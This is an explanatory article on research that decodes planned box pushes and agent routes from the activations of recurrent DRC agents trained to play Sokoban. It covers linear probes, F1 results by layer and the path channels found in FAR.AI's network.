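# Decoding planned box pushes and agent routes from the activations of Sokoban agents

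## Sokoban, the recurrent agent and what would count as a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes until every box stands on a target square. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error, use it as a benchmark for planning because one careless push early in a level can make the level impossible to solve. Some neural networks learn to play it well through model-free training, which gives them no model of the game and no built-in procedure for looking ahead. Researchers examined the internal activations of such networks (the numbers a network computes on its way from input to output) and could predict from them, with fair accuracy, whether the agent would later step onto each square, whether it would push a box off that square, and in which direction.

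Most of the evidence comes from two papers. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, read the map with simple classifiers. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read it directly from individual parts of the network's state and traced some of the mechanisms that build it. This second group, at the research organisation FAR.AI, studied a network that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had trained for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The two networks share a design, but each group trained its own, so measurements from one may not hold for the other. The groups are also not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of all three papers.

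### The puzzle and its levels

At each move the agent steps up, down, left or right. It can push boxes but not pull them. If the square ahead holds a box, the box moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or a second box blocks it, in which case nothing moves.

This last rule makes mistakes permanent. To push a box to the left, the agent has to stand on its right. A box in a corner has walls on two adjacent sides, so the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out, and the box is stuck. A box against a long unbroken wall can be pushed along the wall but not away from it. Other traps depend on more distant parts of the level. Bush and colleagues built levels in which one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, while another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but blocks the agent from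 entering the corridor. A player can recognize that push as a mistake only by taking the far box into account beforehand.

Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the board. This result concerns boards of unlimited size, and ordinary search still works on the small boards in this research. When Taufeeque and colleagues ran A\*, a standard search algorithm that finds optimal solutions, it took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor.

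The levels come from Boxoban, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) published as *boxoban levels*. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10x10 grid whose outer ring is always wall, leaving a playable area of 8x8. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels, all taken directly from a random generator. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) explain how they made the medium and hard sets. For the medium set, they trained a small network, wiped its memory at every step, and kept only new levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts, which gave them 450,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. For the hard set, they trained a larger network on a mixture of easy and medium levels until it solved about 85% of them. They then went through a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that this network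 failed to solve in ten attempts.

So "hard" here means hard for an earlier network of the same family, which may differ from what a person or an exhaustive search would find hard. Levels passed the medium filter because a network with no memory between moves could not solve them, so they probably favour agents that can carry information from one move to the next.

### One move of a DRC agent

The agent in both studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced at DeepMind. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that carries a state forward in time and uses learned gates to control what enters the state, what stays and what comes out. A ConvLSTM arranges this state as a grid and computes its gates by convolution, sliding the same small block of weights, the kernel, over every position. DRC(D,N) is a stack of D such layers that runs N times per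 move, and both groups study DRC(3,3).

For each move, an encoder made of a few convolutions turns the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers per square. The bottom layer combines this encoding with its own earlier state and the latest output of the top layer. Each of the other two layers takes the encoding and the new output of the layer below it. The network makes three passes through the three layers, called ticks, on the same observation, so it performs nine layer updates before every move. The state then carries over to the next move.

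Each layer holds two grids of activations, the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$. Each grid consists of 32 board-shaped sheets, the channels. In FAR.AI's network, a layer updates them at each tick in two stages. For each of its four gates, $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$, it first computes a weighted sum of its inputs. With $q$ standing for any one of the gates, the sum is

$$z_q = E_q * e + B_q * h^{\text{below}} + R_q * h^{\text{old}} + b_q .$$

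The layer then turns the four sums into gate values and renews its state with them:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i &= \tanh(z_i), \quad o = \tanh(z_o), \quad j = \sigma(z_j), \quad f = \sigma(z_f)\\
c^{\text{new}} &= i \odot j + f \odot c^{\text{old}}\\
h^{\text{new}} &= o \odot \tanh(c^{\text{new}})
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $e$ is the encoded board, $h^{\text{below}}$ is the hidden state of the layer below at the current tick, and $h^{\text{old}}$ and $c^{\text{old}}$ are the layer's own two grids from the previous tick. Each layer has its own learned kernels $E_q$, $B_q$ and $R_q$ and its own learned constant $b_q$. The star stands for convolution and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The bottom layer uses the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick as its $h^{\text{below}}$.

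The four gates have the same form but different functions. Gate $i$ supplies new content, which can be positive or negative, and gate $j$ sets how much of it is added to the cell state. Gate $f$, the forget gate, sets how much of the old cell state is kept. Gate $o$ scales the layer's output. The original equations of Guez and colleagues use different letters for the first two gates but are equivalent except for the output gate. Theirs uses $\sigma$, so it can only dampen a signal, whereas FAR.AI's uses $\tanh$ and can also reverse the signal's sign.

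These parts do not all matter equally. In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced one quantity at a time with its average value at the first tick of every move. The network solved no levels when they replaced $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$. Replacing the old cell state reduced performance by about 21%, and replacing the forget gate reduced it by under 3%. They therefore treat the old cell state as a constant $\mu$ and use the approximation $h^{\text{new}} \approx o \odot \tanh(i \odot j + \mu)$. A 21% loss is a fair amount to ignore, but the approximation does place most of the information carried between ticks in the hidden state, which is what FAR.AI's later analysis examines. Bush and colleagues instead read the cell state of their own network. In FAR.AI's network, the hidden and cell states look much alike.

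Two features of this design make the map readable. First, the recurrent kernels are 3x3, so in one layer update an activation can influence only its own square and the eight around it. A signal spreading this way moves at most three squares per tick and nine per move. A winding route can be longer than nine squares, and the network cannot lay out such a route from one end within a single move by this means alone. Second, the state keeps the layout of the board, so position (x, y) in a layer corresponds to square (x, y). Training does not force the network to store facts about a square at that square's position, but the convolutions make it easy to do so, and Bush and colleagues took this as their starting hypothesis. In FAR.AI's network, some channels are offset by a fixed shift of a square or two, which the researchers correct for.

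Two parts of the design get around the slow spreading. The first is FAR.AI's encoder, which consists of two 4x4 convolutions with no nonlinearity between them. Together with a 3x3 gate kernel, they act as one 9x9 kernel, so a wall four squares away can affect a gate immediately. The second is a step that Guez and colleagues call pool-and-inject. It takes the mean and maximum of each channel over the whole board, applies a linear transformation and feeds the result back to every square at the next tick. Each square can then receive a signal that a channel is active somewhere on the board, but the signal doesn't include the location.

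After the third tick, a small output network flattens the top layer's hidden state into one long list and uses it to compute a score for each possible move and a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. Because of the flattening, the full agent works on only one board size, though the convolutional layers alone could handle others.

### Two networks, trained separately

Both groups trained with IMPALA, an actor-critic method. The "actor" is the part that chooses moves and the "critic" is the value estimate. After the agent has played, the method changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

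$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the move that the agent made, $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ the probability that the network gave it, $v_t$ the value estimate and $g_t$ an estimate of the reward that followed. Moves that turned out better than the critic expected become more likely, and the others less likely. The rule contains no target for the activations inside the network and no reference to routes. If routes appear there, it is because they helped to earn reward.

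Both set-ups give +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every move. They differ in the size of that penalty and in several other ways.

| | Network of Bush and colleagues | FAR.AI's network (Taufeeque and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8x8 grid, one of seven symbols per square | 10x10 colour image, one pixel per square |
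| Encoder kernels | 3x3 | 4x4, two in a row |
| Choices per move | four directions, or stand still | four directions |
| Charge per move | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Time limit in training | 115 to 120 moves | 91 to 120 moves |
| Length of training | 250 million moves | 2.003 billion moves |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

Both networks learned from the 900,000 unfiltered training levels, and both discount later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per move. At that rate, the 10-point bonus for finishing a level counts for about 4 points when it is 30 moves away, the median solution length in the training set. The penalty per move also favors short solutions, but it is much larger for the second agent, FAR.AI's. Over a hundred moves, the first agent loses 1 point and FAR.AI's loses 10, as much as the finishing bonus, so FAR.AI's agent has a much stronger incentive to finish quickly. It also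 can't stand still, so if it needs more time before committing to a push, it has to keep walking.

FAR.AI's network has 1,285,125 parameters, whereas Guez and colleagues reported about 2.04 million for the same design. Taufeeque and colleagues asked them about the difference and learned that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the published figures were typographical errors. The copy's learning curve is also compatible with the original's, although achieving this took a good deal of work. The trained network solves 76.6% of the medium validation levels, which leaves many failures to study.

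### What behaviour could and could not settle

Decision-time planning usually means choosing the current move by predicting and evaluating the long-run consequences of possible future moves. Standard examples have built-in components for this. The game-playing system MuZero, for instance, learns a model of its environment and runs a tree search over that model before it acts. A DRC agent has neither component, but in 2019 Guez and colleagues asked whether it might plan anyway.

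They took what they called a behaviourist approach, judging planning by what an agent can do rather than by whether it uses a particular mechanism. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly just because it performs no explicit look-ahead. A planner, they said, should be able to handle new situations drawn from an enormous number of possibilities, learn from relatively little data, and benefit from extra time to think.

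After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels. In the same comparison, I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model, solved 84%, and ATreeC and VIN, two networks structured like planning algorithms, solved less than 60%. When the researchers cut the training set to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), the version with one layer and one tick. DRC(3,3) had trained only on boards with four boxes, but its performance dropped by just 3.5% on boards with seven. Making it stay still for a few steps at the start of a level, so that it could compute without acting, raised its success on medium levels by about 5%. FAR.AI's *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) describes a level in which the agent gets into an unsolvable position without this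 extra thinking time but solves the puzzle with it.

All of this is consistent with an agent that plans, but also with agents that don't. In the same comparison, a large residual network solved 96% of the levels, although it has no recurrent state and so cannot keep a plan from one move to the next. Either that network plans afresh within a single pass or a high score does not require planning, and we cannot tell which from the score. Local rules that work box by box could explain success with seven boxes. The benefit of thinking time is more suggestive of planning, but extra ticks would help any recurrent network whose activations take several ticks to settle, whatever those activations represented. Bush and colleagues say the behaviour might instead result from complex learned heuristics.

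They therefore moved the question inside the network, and for that they needed a definition that an inspection of activations could test. A plan, in their sense, is a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. it forms plans;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. the plans influence how it acts.

The definition is close to usage in classical AI and neuroscience. It doesn't require an explicit world model, as definitions in reinforcement learning commonly do. The agent must predict consequences, but it can do so by any means.

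The second condition, evaluation, is important and also the hardest to test. An agent could predict its own moves and act on that prediction without ever checking whether those moves lead to a good outcome. It would meet the other two conditions but would be following something more like a timetable than a plan. As signs of evaluation, Bush and colleagues look for cases in which the network avoids or improves a bad plan, for instance by giving up a route that turns out to be blocked.

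In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues instead define plans and search separately. They call a plan "causally represented" if a simple model $m$ can extract it from the network's state, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$, and if changing that state changes the agent's later actions to match. Here $z_t$ is the current neural state, $s_k$ is a possible later position in the game, and $a_k$ is the action the agent takes there. This definition covers forming a plan and acting on it. Their definition of search covers comparing rival plans, and the two groups have reached different conclusions about whether the network meets it.

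### Linear probes

To test any of this, researchers have to turn thousands of activations into a statement such as "a box will leave this square to the right". They usually do this with a linear probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations of a finished network without changing the network.

The researcher first picks a property with a fixed set of classes, say the number of empty targets on the board: one, two, three or four. The agent then plays many levels, and for each position the researcher records a vector of activations $g$ together with the correct class. For every class $k$ the probe learns a vector of weights $w_k$ and computes a score

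$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g,$$

which is just a weighted sum of the activations. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and accuracy on levels outside the probe's training data shows how well it works. With plans, the property lies in the future: where the agent will next step, or which way a box will next go. The researcher has to let the agent finish the level first and label the earlier positions afterwards.

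A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the network computed it. The game is deterministic, and after training the agent of Bush and colleagues always takes its highest-scoring move, so the starting board determines everything the agent will do. A powerful enough decoder could therefore predict all of it from the board alone, by learning to imitate the agent. Bush and colleagues guard against this in two ways. They keep the probes small, so that a probe can do little computation itself. One that reads a single square has 160 weights, 32 for each of five classes. They also train a second set of probes on the raw observation. If these predict much worse, the layers between the observation and the activations must have computed the property.

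Even then, the network might compute the property and never use it. Taufeeque and colleagues make this point about probes in general, and they test for use by changing the activations so that the probe's reading changes, then checking whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. Their later work on the same network found that the probes had put weight both on the channels that carry the route and on channels that merely vary with it. Edits made through the probes steered the agent less reliably than edits to the channels that carry the route. A probe can thus accurately predict what the agent will do and still be a poor guide to where in the network the decision is made. When a probe fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the property may be absent or may be present in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

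## Probes that read one board square at a time

Before they could train linear probes, Bush and colleagues had to guess which properties a planning agent would track. In Sokoban, what happens on a square in one move depends only on that square and a few nearby squares, so they reasoned that an agent might well store its plan as separate facts about individual squares instead of one description of the whole board. They chose two such facts, one about the agent and one about the boxes, and trained probes to predict both for every square.

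### The two labels

The first label, agent approach direction, is the direction of the agent's next move onto a square. The second, box push direction, is the direction in which the next box to leave a square will move. Each label takes one of five values: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER.

To write this exactly, take a square $s$ and a moment $t$ in the episode. Let $\tau_A$ be the first move after $t$ in which the agent enters $s$, and let $\tau_B$ be the first move after $t$ in which the agent pushes a box off $s$. If $d(\tau)$ is the direction in which the agent moves at $\tau$, the two labels are

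$$C_A(s,t) = d(\tau_A), \qquad C_B(s,t) = d(\tau_B),$$

and a label is NEVER if no such move occurs before the episode ends. The same function $d$ serves for both because a box always travels in the direction of the agent pushing it.

Bush and colleagues state that the classes correspond to the agent's movement directions. LEFT as an agent approach direction therefore means that the agent moves left onto the square, coming from the square to the right. The paper's definition is easy to misread because its example has the agent stepping onto a square "from the left".

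The two labels always agree on a square that holds a box, because the agent can enter that square only by pushing the box off it, so both labels describe the same event. They can differ on other squares, since the agent walks over many squares that no box will ever cross.

Both labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers can assign them only after the episode ends. Bush and colleagues define a label as a function of the board, the square, the earlier observations in the episode and the network's weights. The recurrent state carries the earlier observations forward, so they can affect later moves. The weights matter because a different network, or the same network earlier in training, may play the level differently and so give the same board different labels.

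### A worked example

A walled corridor of six squares has targets on squares 1 and 6, boxes on squares 2 and 4, and the agent on square 3. Suppose the agent moves right twice, pushing the right-hand box to square 6, and then left three times, pushing the other box onto square 1 with the last move. The table gives the labels at the start and after the first push.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
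|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | target | box | agent | box | empty | target |
| Agent approach direction | NEVER | LEFT | LEFT | RIGHT | RIGHT | NEVER |
| Box push direction | NEVER | LEFT | NEVER | RIGHT | RIGHT | NEVER |
| **After the first push** | target | box | empty | agent | box | target |
| Agent approach direction | NEVER | LEFT | LEFT | LEFT | RIGHT | NEVER |
| Box push direction | NEVER | LEFT | NEVER | NEVER | RIGHT | NEVER |

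The agent enters square 4 twice, first moving right with the box and later moving left on its way back. The square's agent label starts as RIGHT, for the first crossing, and changes to LEFT once the agent has made that move. The box label on the same square changes from RIGHT to NEVER, because no other box will leave it. All other labels stay the same. In general, a move can change the correct labels only on the square the agent has just entered, because the next crossing of every other square is still the same. The researchers still have to update the labels after every move, and a probe that always gave the starting labels would soon be out of date.

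Square 5 has the box label RIGHT at the start, although no box is on it yet, because the labels describe the box's whole route. The target squares have the label NEVER because a box that reaches one stays there.

The agent could also have pushed the left-hand box first and saved a move. In that case it would next enter square 3 moving right, so the starting label there would be RIGHT instead of LEFT. The box labels would be the same, since they don't show which box goes first.

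### How the probes work

Bush and colleagues expected the cell state to follow the layout of the board, so they gave each probe only the activations at or around the square being probed. The 1x1 probe receives the 32 activations at that square and has 160 weights. The 3x3 probe also receives the activations at the eight surrounding positions, giving it 288 inputs and 1,440 weights.

Logistic regression turns the five weighted sums $l_k$, one for each class, into probabilities,

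$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_{m} e^{l_m}},$$

and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct class. The researchers implemented the probes as convolutions, so the same weights serve every square of the board. A probe therefore can't learn that, say, squares near the edge rarely see a push. It has to get its answer from the activations.

They trained a separate probe for each label at each of the three layers, using the cell state after the last of the three ticks in a move. The training data came from 3,000 episodes that the finished agent played on unfiltered training levels, which produced about 106,600 board positions. The test data came from 1,000 episodes on unfiltered validation levels, or about 25,700 positions. Each position has 64 squares, which gives about 6.8 million labelled squares for training and 1.6 million for testing. Successive positions in an episode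 are nearly identical, though, so the data contain much less information than the same number of independent squares would.

The researchers repeated the probe training from five random starting points. For the 1x1 probes on the cell state, the F1 score of each class varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This shows that the fitting is stable, but all five probes read the same agent, so the result doesn't measure how much agents differ.

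### Scores by layer

Most squares have the label NEVER. The published scores imply a share of roughly four in five for the agent's moves and nine in ten for box pushes. Plain accuracy would therefore flatter a useless probe: one that always answered NEVER would be right about 90% of the time on box pushes. Bush and colleagues use macro F1 instead. For each class $k$, precision $P_k$ is the share of the probe's answers $k$ that are correct, and recall $R_k$ is the share of true cases of $k$ that the probe finds. The score combines them and then averages over the five classes:

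$$F_k = \frac{2 P_k R_k}{P_k + R_k}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k} F_k .$$

The probe that always predicts NEVER gets a macro F1 of only about 19% on box pushes, because it scores zero on all four directions. The results below, in per cent, are averages of the class scores in Bush and colleagues' appendix.

| Label and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
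| Agent approach direction, 1x1 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 22.6 |
| Agent approach direction, 3x3 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 46.2 |
| Box push direction, 1x1 | 86.8 | 93.5 | 87.4 | 25.4 |
| Box push direction, 3x3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 52.3 |

The best 1x1 probe predicts box pushes from layer 2. Its UP predictions are correct 90.5% of the time, and it identifies 92.0% of the squares where the correct answer is UP. Its scores for the other three directions are about the same.

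The last column shows results for probes that receive the raw observation instead of the cell state. The 1x1 probe's input is one of seven symbols, such as a wall or a box on a target, so it can only make one fixed prediction for each symbol. It never predicts UP, DOWN or LEFT for either label. It sometimes predicts RIGHT, with a precision of 27.07% for both labels. The most likely explanation for the identical precision is that the probe predicts RIGHT for every box that is not yet on a target, since the two labels always agree on those squares.

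This baseline is linear and uses only the current contents of a small patch, whereas the cell state is computed nonlinearly from a much larger area and from earlier moves. The gap therefore shows that a weighted sum of nearby symbols is not enough to predict the labels. However, a nonlinear classifier given the whole board, or perhaps even a probe on an untrained network, might narrow the gap.

Bush and colleagues note that the scores differ little between layers. They conclude that all three layers represent the labels, and suggest that the network refines its plan from one layer to the next. The averages hide some variation in individual directions. With 1x1 probes for box pushes, LEFT is the easiest direction to read in layer 1 (F1 of 89.5%) and the hardest in layer 3 (80.6%). With 3x3 probes this difference almost disappears.

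### Why the small gain from 3x3 probes matters

A single position in the cell state contains most of what a linear probe can get from the 3x3 patch around it. Going from a 1x1 to a 3x3 probe adds between 1 and 8 points. The gain would be much larger if the network spread the information about each square over several neighbouring positions. On the raw observation, the same change adds 24 points for the agent's moves and 27 for box pushes, because the symbol on a square is little help in predicting its future and the walls and boxes around it are more useful.

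Bush and colleagues call the improvement minimal, which slightly understates it. For box pushes in layers 1 and 3, the larger probe roughly halves the gap to a perfect score. The larger probe could do better even if the network doesn't spread each label over several squares. Routes are continuous, so a strong signal for RIGHT on one square makes RIGHT more likely on the next, and a 3x3 probe can use this to correct a weak signal on the middle square. The larger probe would also have an advantage if some activations were slightly displaced, as they are in FAR.AI's network.

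The researchers also tested 5x5 and 7x7 probes, which by the same count have 4,000 and 7,840 weights. Again, scores rose very little for probes on the cell state compared with the rise for probes on the raw observation. The researchers used 1x1 probes for the rest of their work. A practical advantage of these probes is that each set of 32 weights also gives a direction in the cell state of a single square, which they could later add to that square's activations to edit the plan.

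### Other labels the network might have used

The probes scored well on both labels, but they could also score well on a label that is merely related to the one the network uses. Bush and colleagues therefore tried several alternative labels.

Bush and colleagues first removed the directions from the labels, so that the probe had to predict only whether the agent would step onto a square again, or whether a box would leave it again. The scores rose only mildly, even though choosing between two classes is easier than choosing between five. If the network stored only this simpler information, the new labels should have been much easier to predict, so its state evidently contains the directions too. They suggest that the small difference may come from squares that the agent will visit but where it has not yet decided what to do.

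They then reversed the labels. "Agent exit direction" is the direction in which the agent next leaves a square, and "box approach direction" is the direction in which the next box arrives on it. With 1x1 probes, the original agent label did moderately better than its reverse, and the original box label did slightly better. This may be because, in a push, the agent moves onto a square as the box moves off it, so the original labels describe the same event on the same square. The reversed labels split that event between different squares. Probes could still read the reversed labels to some extent, as expected, because on a continuous route the directions onto and off a square are the same except at corners.

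The last alternative was that the agent might store its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right, and follow it. To test this, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action at each of the next ten steps. Such a list concerns the whole board, so each probe received a layer's entire cell state of 2,048 activations and had 10,240 weights to cover the five possible actions. These probes only slightly outperformed probes trained on the raw observation, an especially poor result given that they had 64 times as many weights as the 1x1 probes. The researchers concluded that the agent does not plan by forming a list of moves.

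That is probably right, though the result strictly rules out only a list that a linear probe can read. In the corridor example, the network could hold the necessary information and a linear probe could still fail. At the start, the agent stands on square 3, with LEFT on the square to its left and RIGHT on the square to its right, so those two labels alone don't determine its next step. But the label on square 3 itself is LEFT, which means the agent will come back to it from square 4 and must therefore go right first. A linear probe can't follow this kind of reasoning from square to square. Bush and colleagues similarly note that the global probes can get some clues about future actions from the maps, but that the maps usually leave it unclear which of the planned paths the agent will follow first.

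### What a decoded plan looks like

Applying the two 1x1 probes to all 64 positions gives two maps of arrows, one for the agent's route and one for the boxes, which together form the decoded plan. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows mostly join into continuous paths. The box arrows tend to lead from a particular box to a particular target, and together the paths solve the level. The agent often has a complete solution very early in an episode.

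A 1x1 probe labels each square using only the activations at that square, and no rule forces its arrows to connect. If the arrows still form a continuous path, that continuity comes from the activations rather than the probe.

The plans also contain errors. In one of the first examples, a single arrow is missing from an otherwise complete route. Bush and colleagues show 18 more positions in their appendix, six for each layer, with the maps from all three layers for each position. They picked the first moment in each episode when the chosen layer's map was a complete solution, but the other layers' maps often contain mistakes. These positions show what the errors look like, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate because the researchers selected them for being correct in at least one layer.

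Errors are much more common in the agent's route than in the box routes. Usually the overall shape of the agent's route is right but a few arrows are wrong, mostly on stretches where the agent walks without pushing a box. The 1x1 probes also score 2 to 8 points lower on the agent's moves than on box pushes. Bush and colleagues take this to mean that the network mainly plans how to push the boxes and then adds agent movements where it needs them.

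The rules of the game may also explain why probes score lower on the agent's route than on box pushes. The agent can often walk between two pushes by several equally short routes. A network can leave that choice open until late without any loss, whereas a wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's route also crosses itself more often than a box's route does, so the agent may cross a square twice, but only the earlier crossing counts as correct. Both effects would lower the probe's score for the agent's route even if the network planned walking and pushing in the same way.

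Bush and colleagues suspect that many of the errors are intermediate stages of the planning process. The errors almost always disappear at later moves, and some appear in only one layer, which could reflect a brief variation in the plan. But the probe can also produce a wrong arrow. A weighted sum of 32 numbers may misread a square where the network's own signal is adequate, and such misreadings could also disappear as the signal gets stronger. A single map isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

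### The earlier probes on FAR.AI's network

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on FAR.AI's network, adapting the labels from Bush and colleagues. Their box label is the direction a box will next move from a given square. They describe their agent label as the direction the agent takes from a square. That would make it the agent exit direction, although they call it the same label Bush and colleagues used.

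Each of these probes reads the hidden state and cell state of all three layers at one square. This gives it 192 numbers as input, compared with 32 for a 1x1 probe on the other network. The researchers added an L1 penalty, which pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. They collected the training data on hard levels instead of unfiltered ones and left out the first five moves of every episode because the plan is still forming then.

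| | Bush and colleagues, 1x1 | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Input per square | cell state of one layer, 32 numbers | hidden and cell states of three layers, 192 numbers |
| Levels | unfiltered, all moves | hard, without the first five moves |
| Score | F1 averaged over classes | F1 over all classes pooled together |
| Box directions | 86.8% to 93.5%, depending on layer | 86.4% |
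| Agent directions | 80.2% to 85.6%, depending on layer | 72.3% |

The scores are not directly comparable. The two groups calculate F1 differently, and hard levels should make prediction more difficult, while leaving out the first moves should make it easier. If the agent label is the exit direction, that may partly explain the lower score, since Bush and colleagues also found this label harder to read. Still, in both networks, probes predict box movements better than agent movements.

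Bush and colleagues scored their probes on 1,000 ordinary validation levels and used simple handmade levels when they edited the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their own test is more demanding because the earlier probes were evaluated on the handmade levels. That reason doesn't apply to the probe scores, but the validation levels are still easier on the whole than the hard set.

The FAR.AI group also found that the box probe predicted, 50 steps in advance, at least 90% of the box moves that the agent eventually made. Fifty steps is a long way ahead in a game where half of the training levels have solutions of 30 moves or fewer. The 90% figure counts only moves that happened, so false arrows elsewhere on the board do not lower it, although they do lower the F1 score.

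Taufeeque and colleagues recognise that, besides box directions, a full plan must include which box to move next and how the agent will walk to it. They trained probes for some of this additional information. A probe for the next box the agent will push reached an F1 of 74.2%, and a probe for the next target it will fill reached 54.3%. So probes can decode the order of the boxes to some degree, but less reliably than their directions.

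Two other probes concerned the state of the whole game. One was for detecting whether the agent was walking in a circle without touching a box. It reached an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Taufeeque and colleagues take this as a sign that the network does not represent whether it is in such a cycle. The other probe predicted the network's own value estimate. It explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer, when given a layer's activations for the whole board, but between 41.0% and 79.2% when given those for single squares. Averaging each channel over the board before applying the probe restored almost all of the accuracy. They think the probe is indirectly counting the squares the agent has yet to step on, because the number of remaining moves almost fully determines the value.

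Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes on single squares to predict the agent's next move. These reached an F1 of 85.0% for left and 92.2% for right. For each direction, they also found a single channel in the top layer's hidden state that did about as well on its own, with F1 scores of 85.1% and 91.7%. This suggests that single channels may also carry the longer routes, and the researchers identified such path channels in later work.

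## Single channels that carry the planned routes

A probe combines dozens of activations into one prediction, but in FAR.AI's network a single activation is often enough. Taufeeque and colleagues found channels in the hidden state where a strong activation on a square means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction, and other channels that encode the agent's moves in the same way. They call these path channels. A researcher can read one without training a classifier, but needs to know its direction, its sign and how far its activations are shifted relative to the board.

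The group had come close to this result in 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the same network. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a set of activations as a few active features drawn from a much larger set, which is useful when a network spreads each property over many activations. In this network, the autoencoders added almost nothing, because every feature the researchers could interpret already existed as a single channel. For the agent's next move, single channels scored on average 5.9 points higher in F1 than the autoencoder's features. One channel marked unsolved boxes and targets with positive values (F1 of 92.8%) and solved targets with negative values (93.0%). The autoencoder needed two features for this and scored slightly lower on both.

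The network's channels may be so easy to read because its gates multiply and squash each channel separately, which favors keeping one quantity in one channel. The encoder has no such nonlinearity, and its individual channels have no special meaning.

### Seven groups of channels

The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers. In *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of the path-channel paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 by hand and sorted them into seven groups.

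| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will be pushed in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | mixtures of several directions, or of box and agent routes |
| Next action, local | 4 | the agent's next move, on the agent's square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | the agent's next move, on all squares at once |
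| Entity | 8 | targets, and in some cases boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | nothing the researchers could identify |

The first three groups contain the 59 path channels. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information.

The box-movement group has three channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. One of the channels for down is L1H17, which is channel 17 in the hidden state of layer 1. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 1 is the middle one. L1H17 becomes strongly negative on squares from which a box will be pushed down, while L1H13 becomes strongly positive on squares from which a box will be pushed right. The sign makes no difference to the network, since the kernels applied to a channel can have negative weights.

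The agent's channels are less uniform. L0H18 responds only when the agent will walk up without a box, whereas L1H29 also responds when it will push one. Among the combined channels, L0H21 is positive for pushes up and negative for pushes to the left. This group is not clearly defined, since the researchers include L1H2 in it but note only pushes to the left for that channel.

Nine of the 20 box-route channels are in the bottom layer, seven are in the middle layer and four are in the top layer. All eight next-action channels are in the top layer, the only one that feeds directly into the output network.

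### Checking the labels

The researchers also tested their labels numerically, because labels that people assign by looking at pictures can reflect what they expected to see. They first had to align the channels with the board, because the activation for a square often appears one position above it, one to the left, or both. According to their published list, only 25 of the 96 channels need no correction. The largest shift is in L1H5, an agent channel displaced two squares up and one to the left. The encoder's 4x4 kernels may cause these shifts, since a kernel of even width has no central square. Because the board has an outer ring of walls, a shift of one square doesn't lose any of the playable area.

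To find each shift, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts a channel's activation $a$ at position $(x,y)$ from 17 features of the board:

$$a(x,y) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \beta_k\, u_k(x+\delta_x,\, y+\delta_y) + \sum_{k=1}^{12} \gamma_k\, m_k(x+\delta_x,\, y+\delta_y)$$

The five features $u_k$ mark the current positions of the agent, empty floor, boxes on targets, boxes off targets and empty targets. The twelve features $m_k$ represent future moves, with three for each direction. One marks squares from which a box will move in that direction, another marks squares from which the agent will, and the third is active on the whole board if the agent's next move is in that direction. The researchers tried every shift from −2 to 2 along both axes, 25 in all, kept the one with the smallest error, and then checked the results by eye.

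The same regression shows how well the features account for each channel. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over the channels in each group.

| Group | All 17 features | Present features only |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent movement, with next action | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Combined path | 48.0% | 23.4% |
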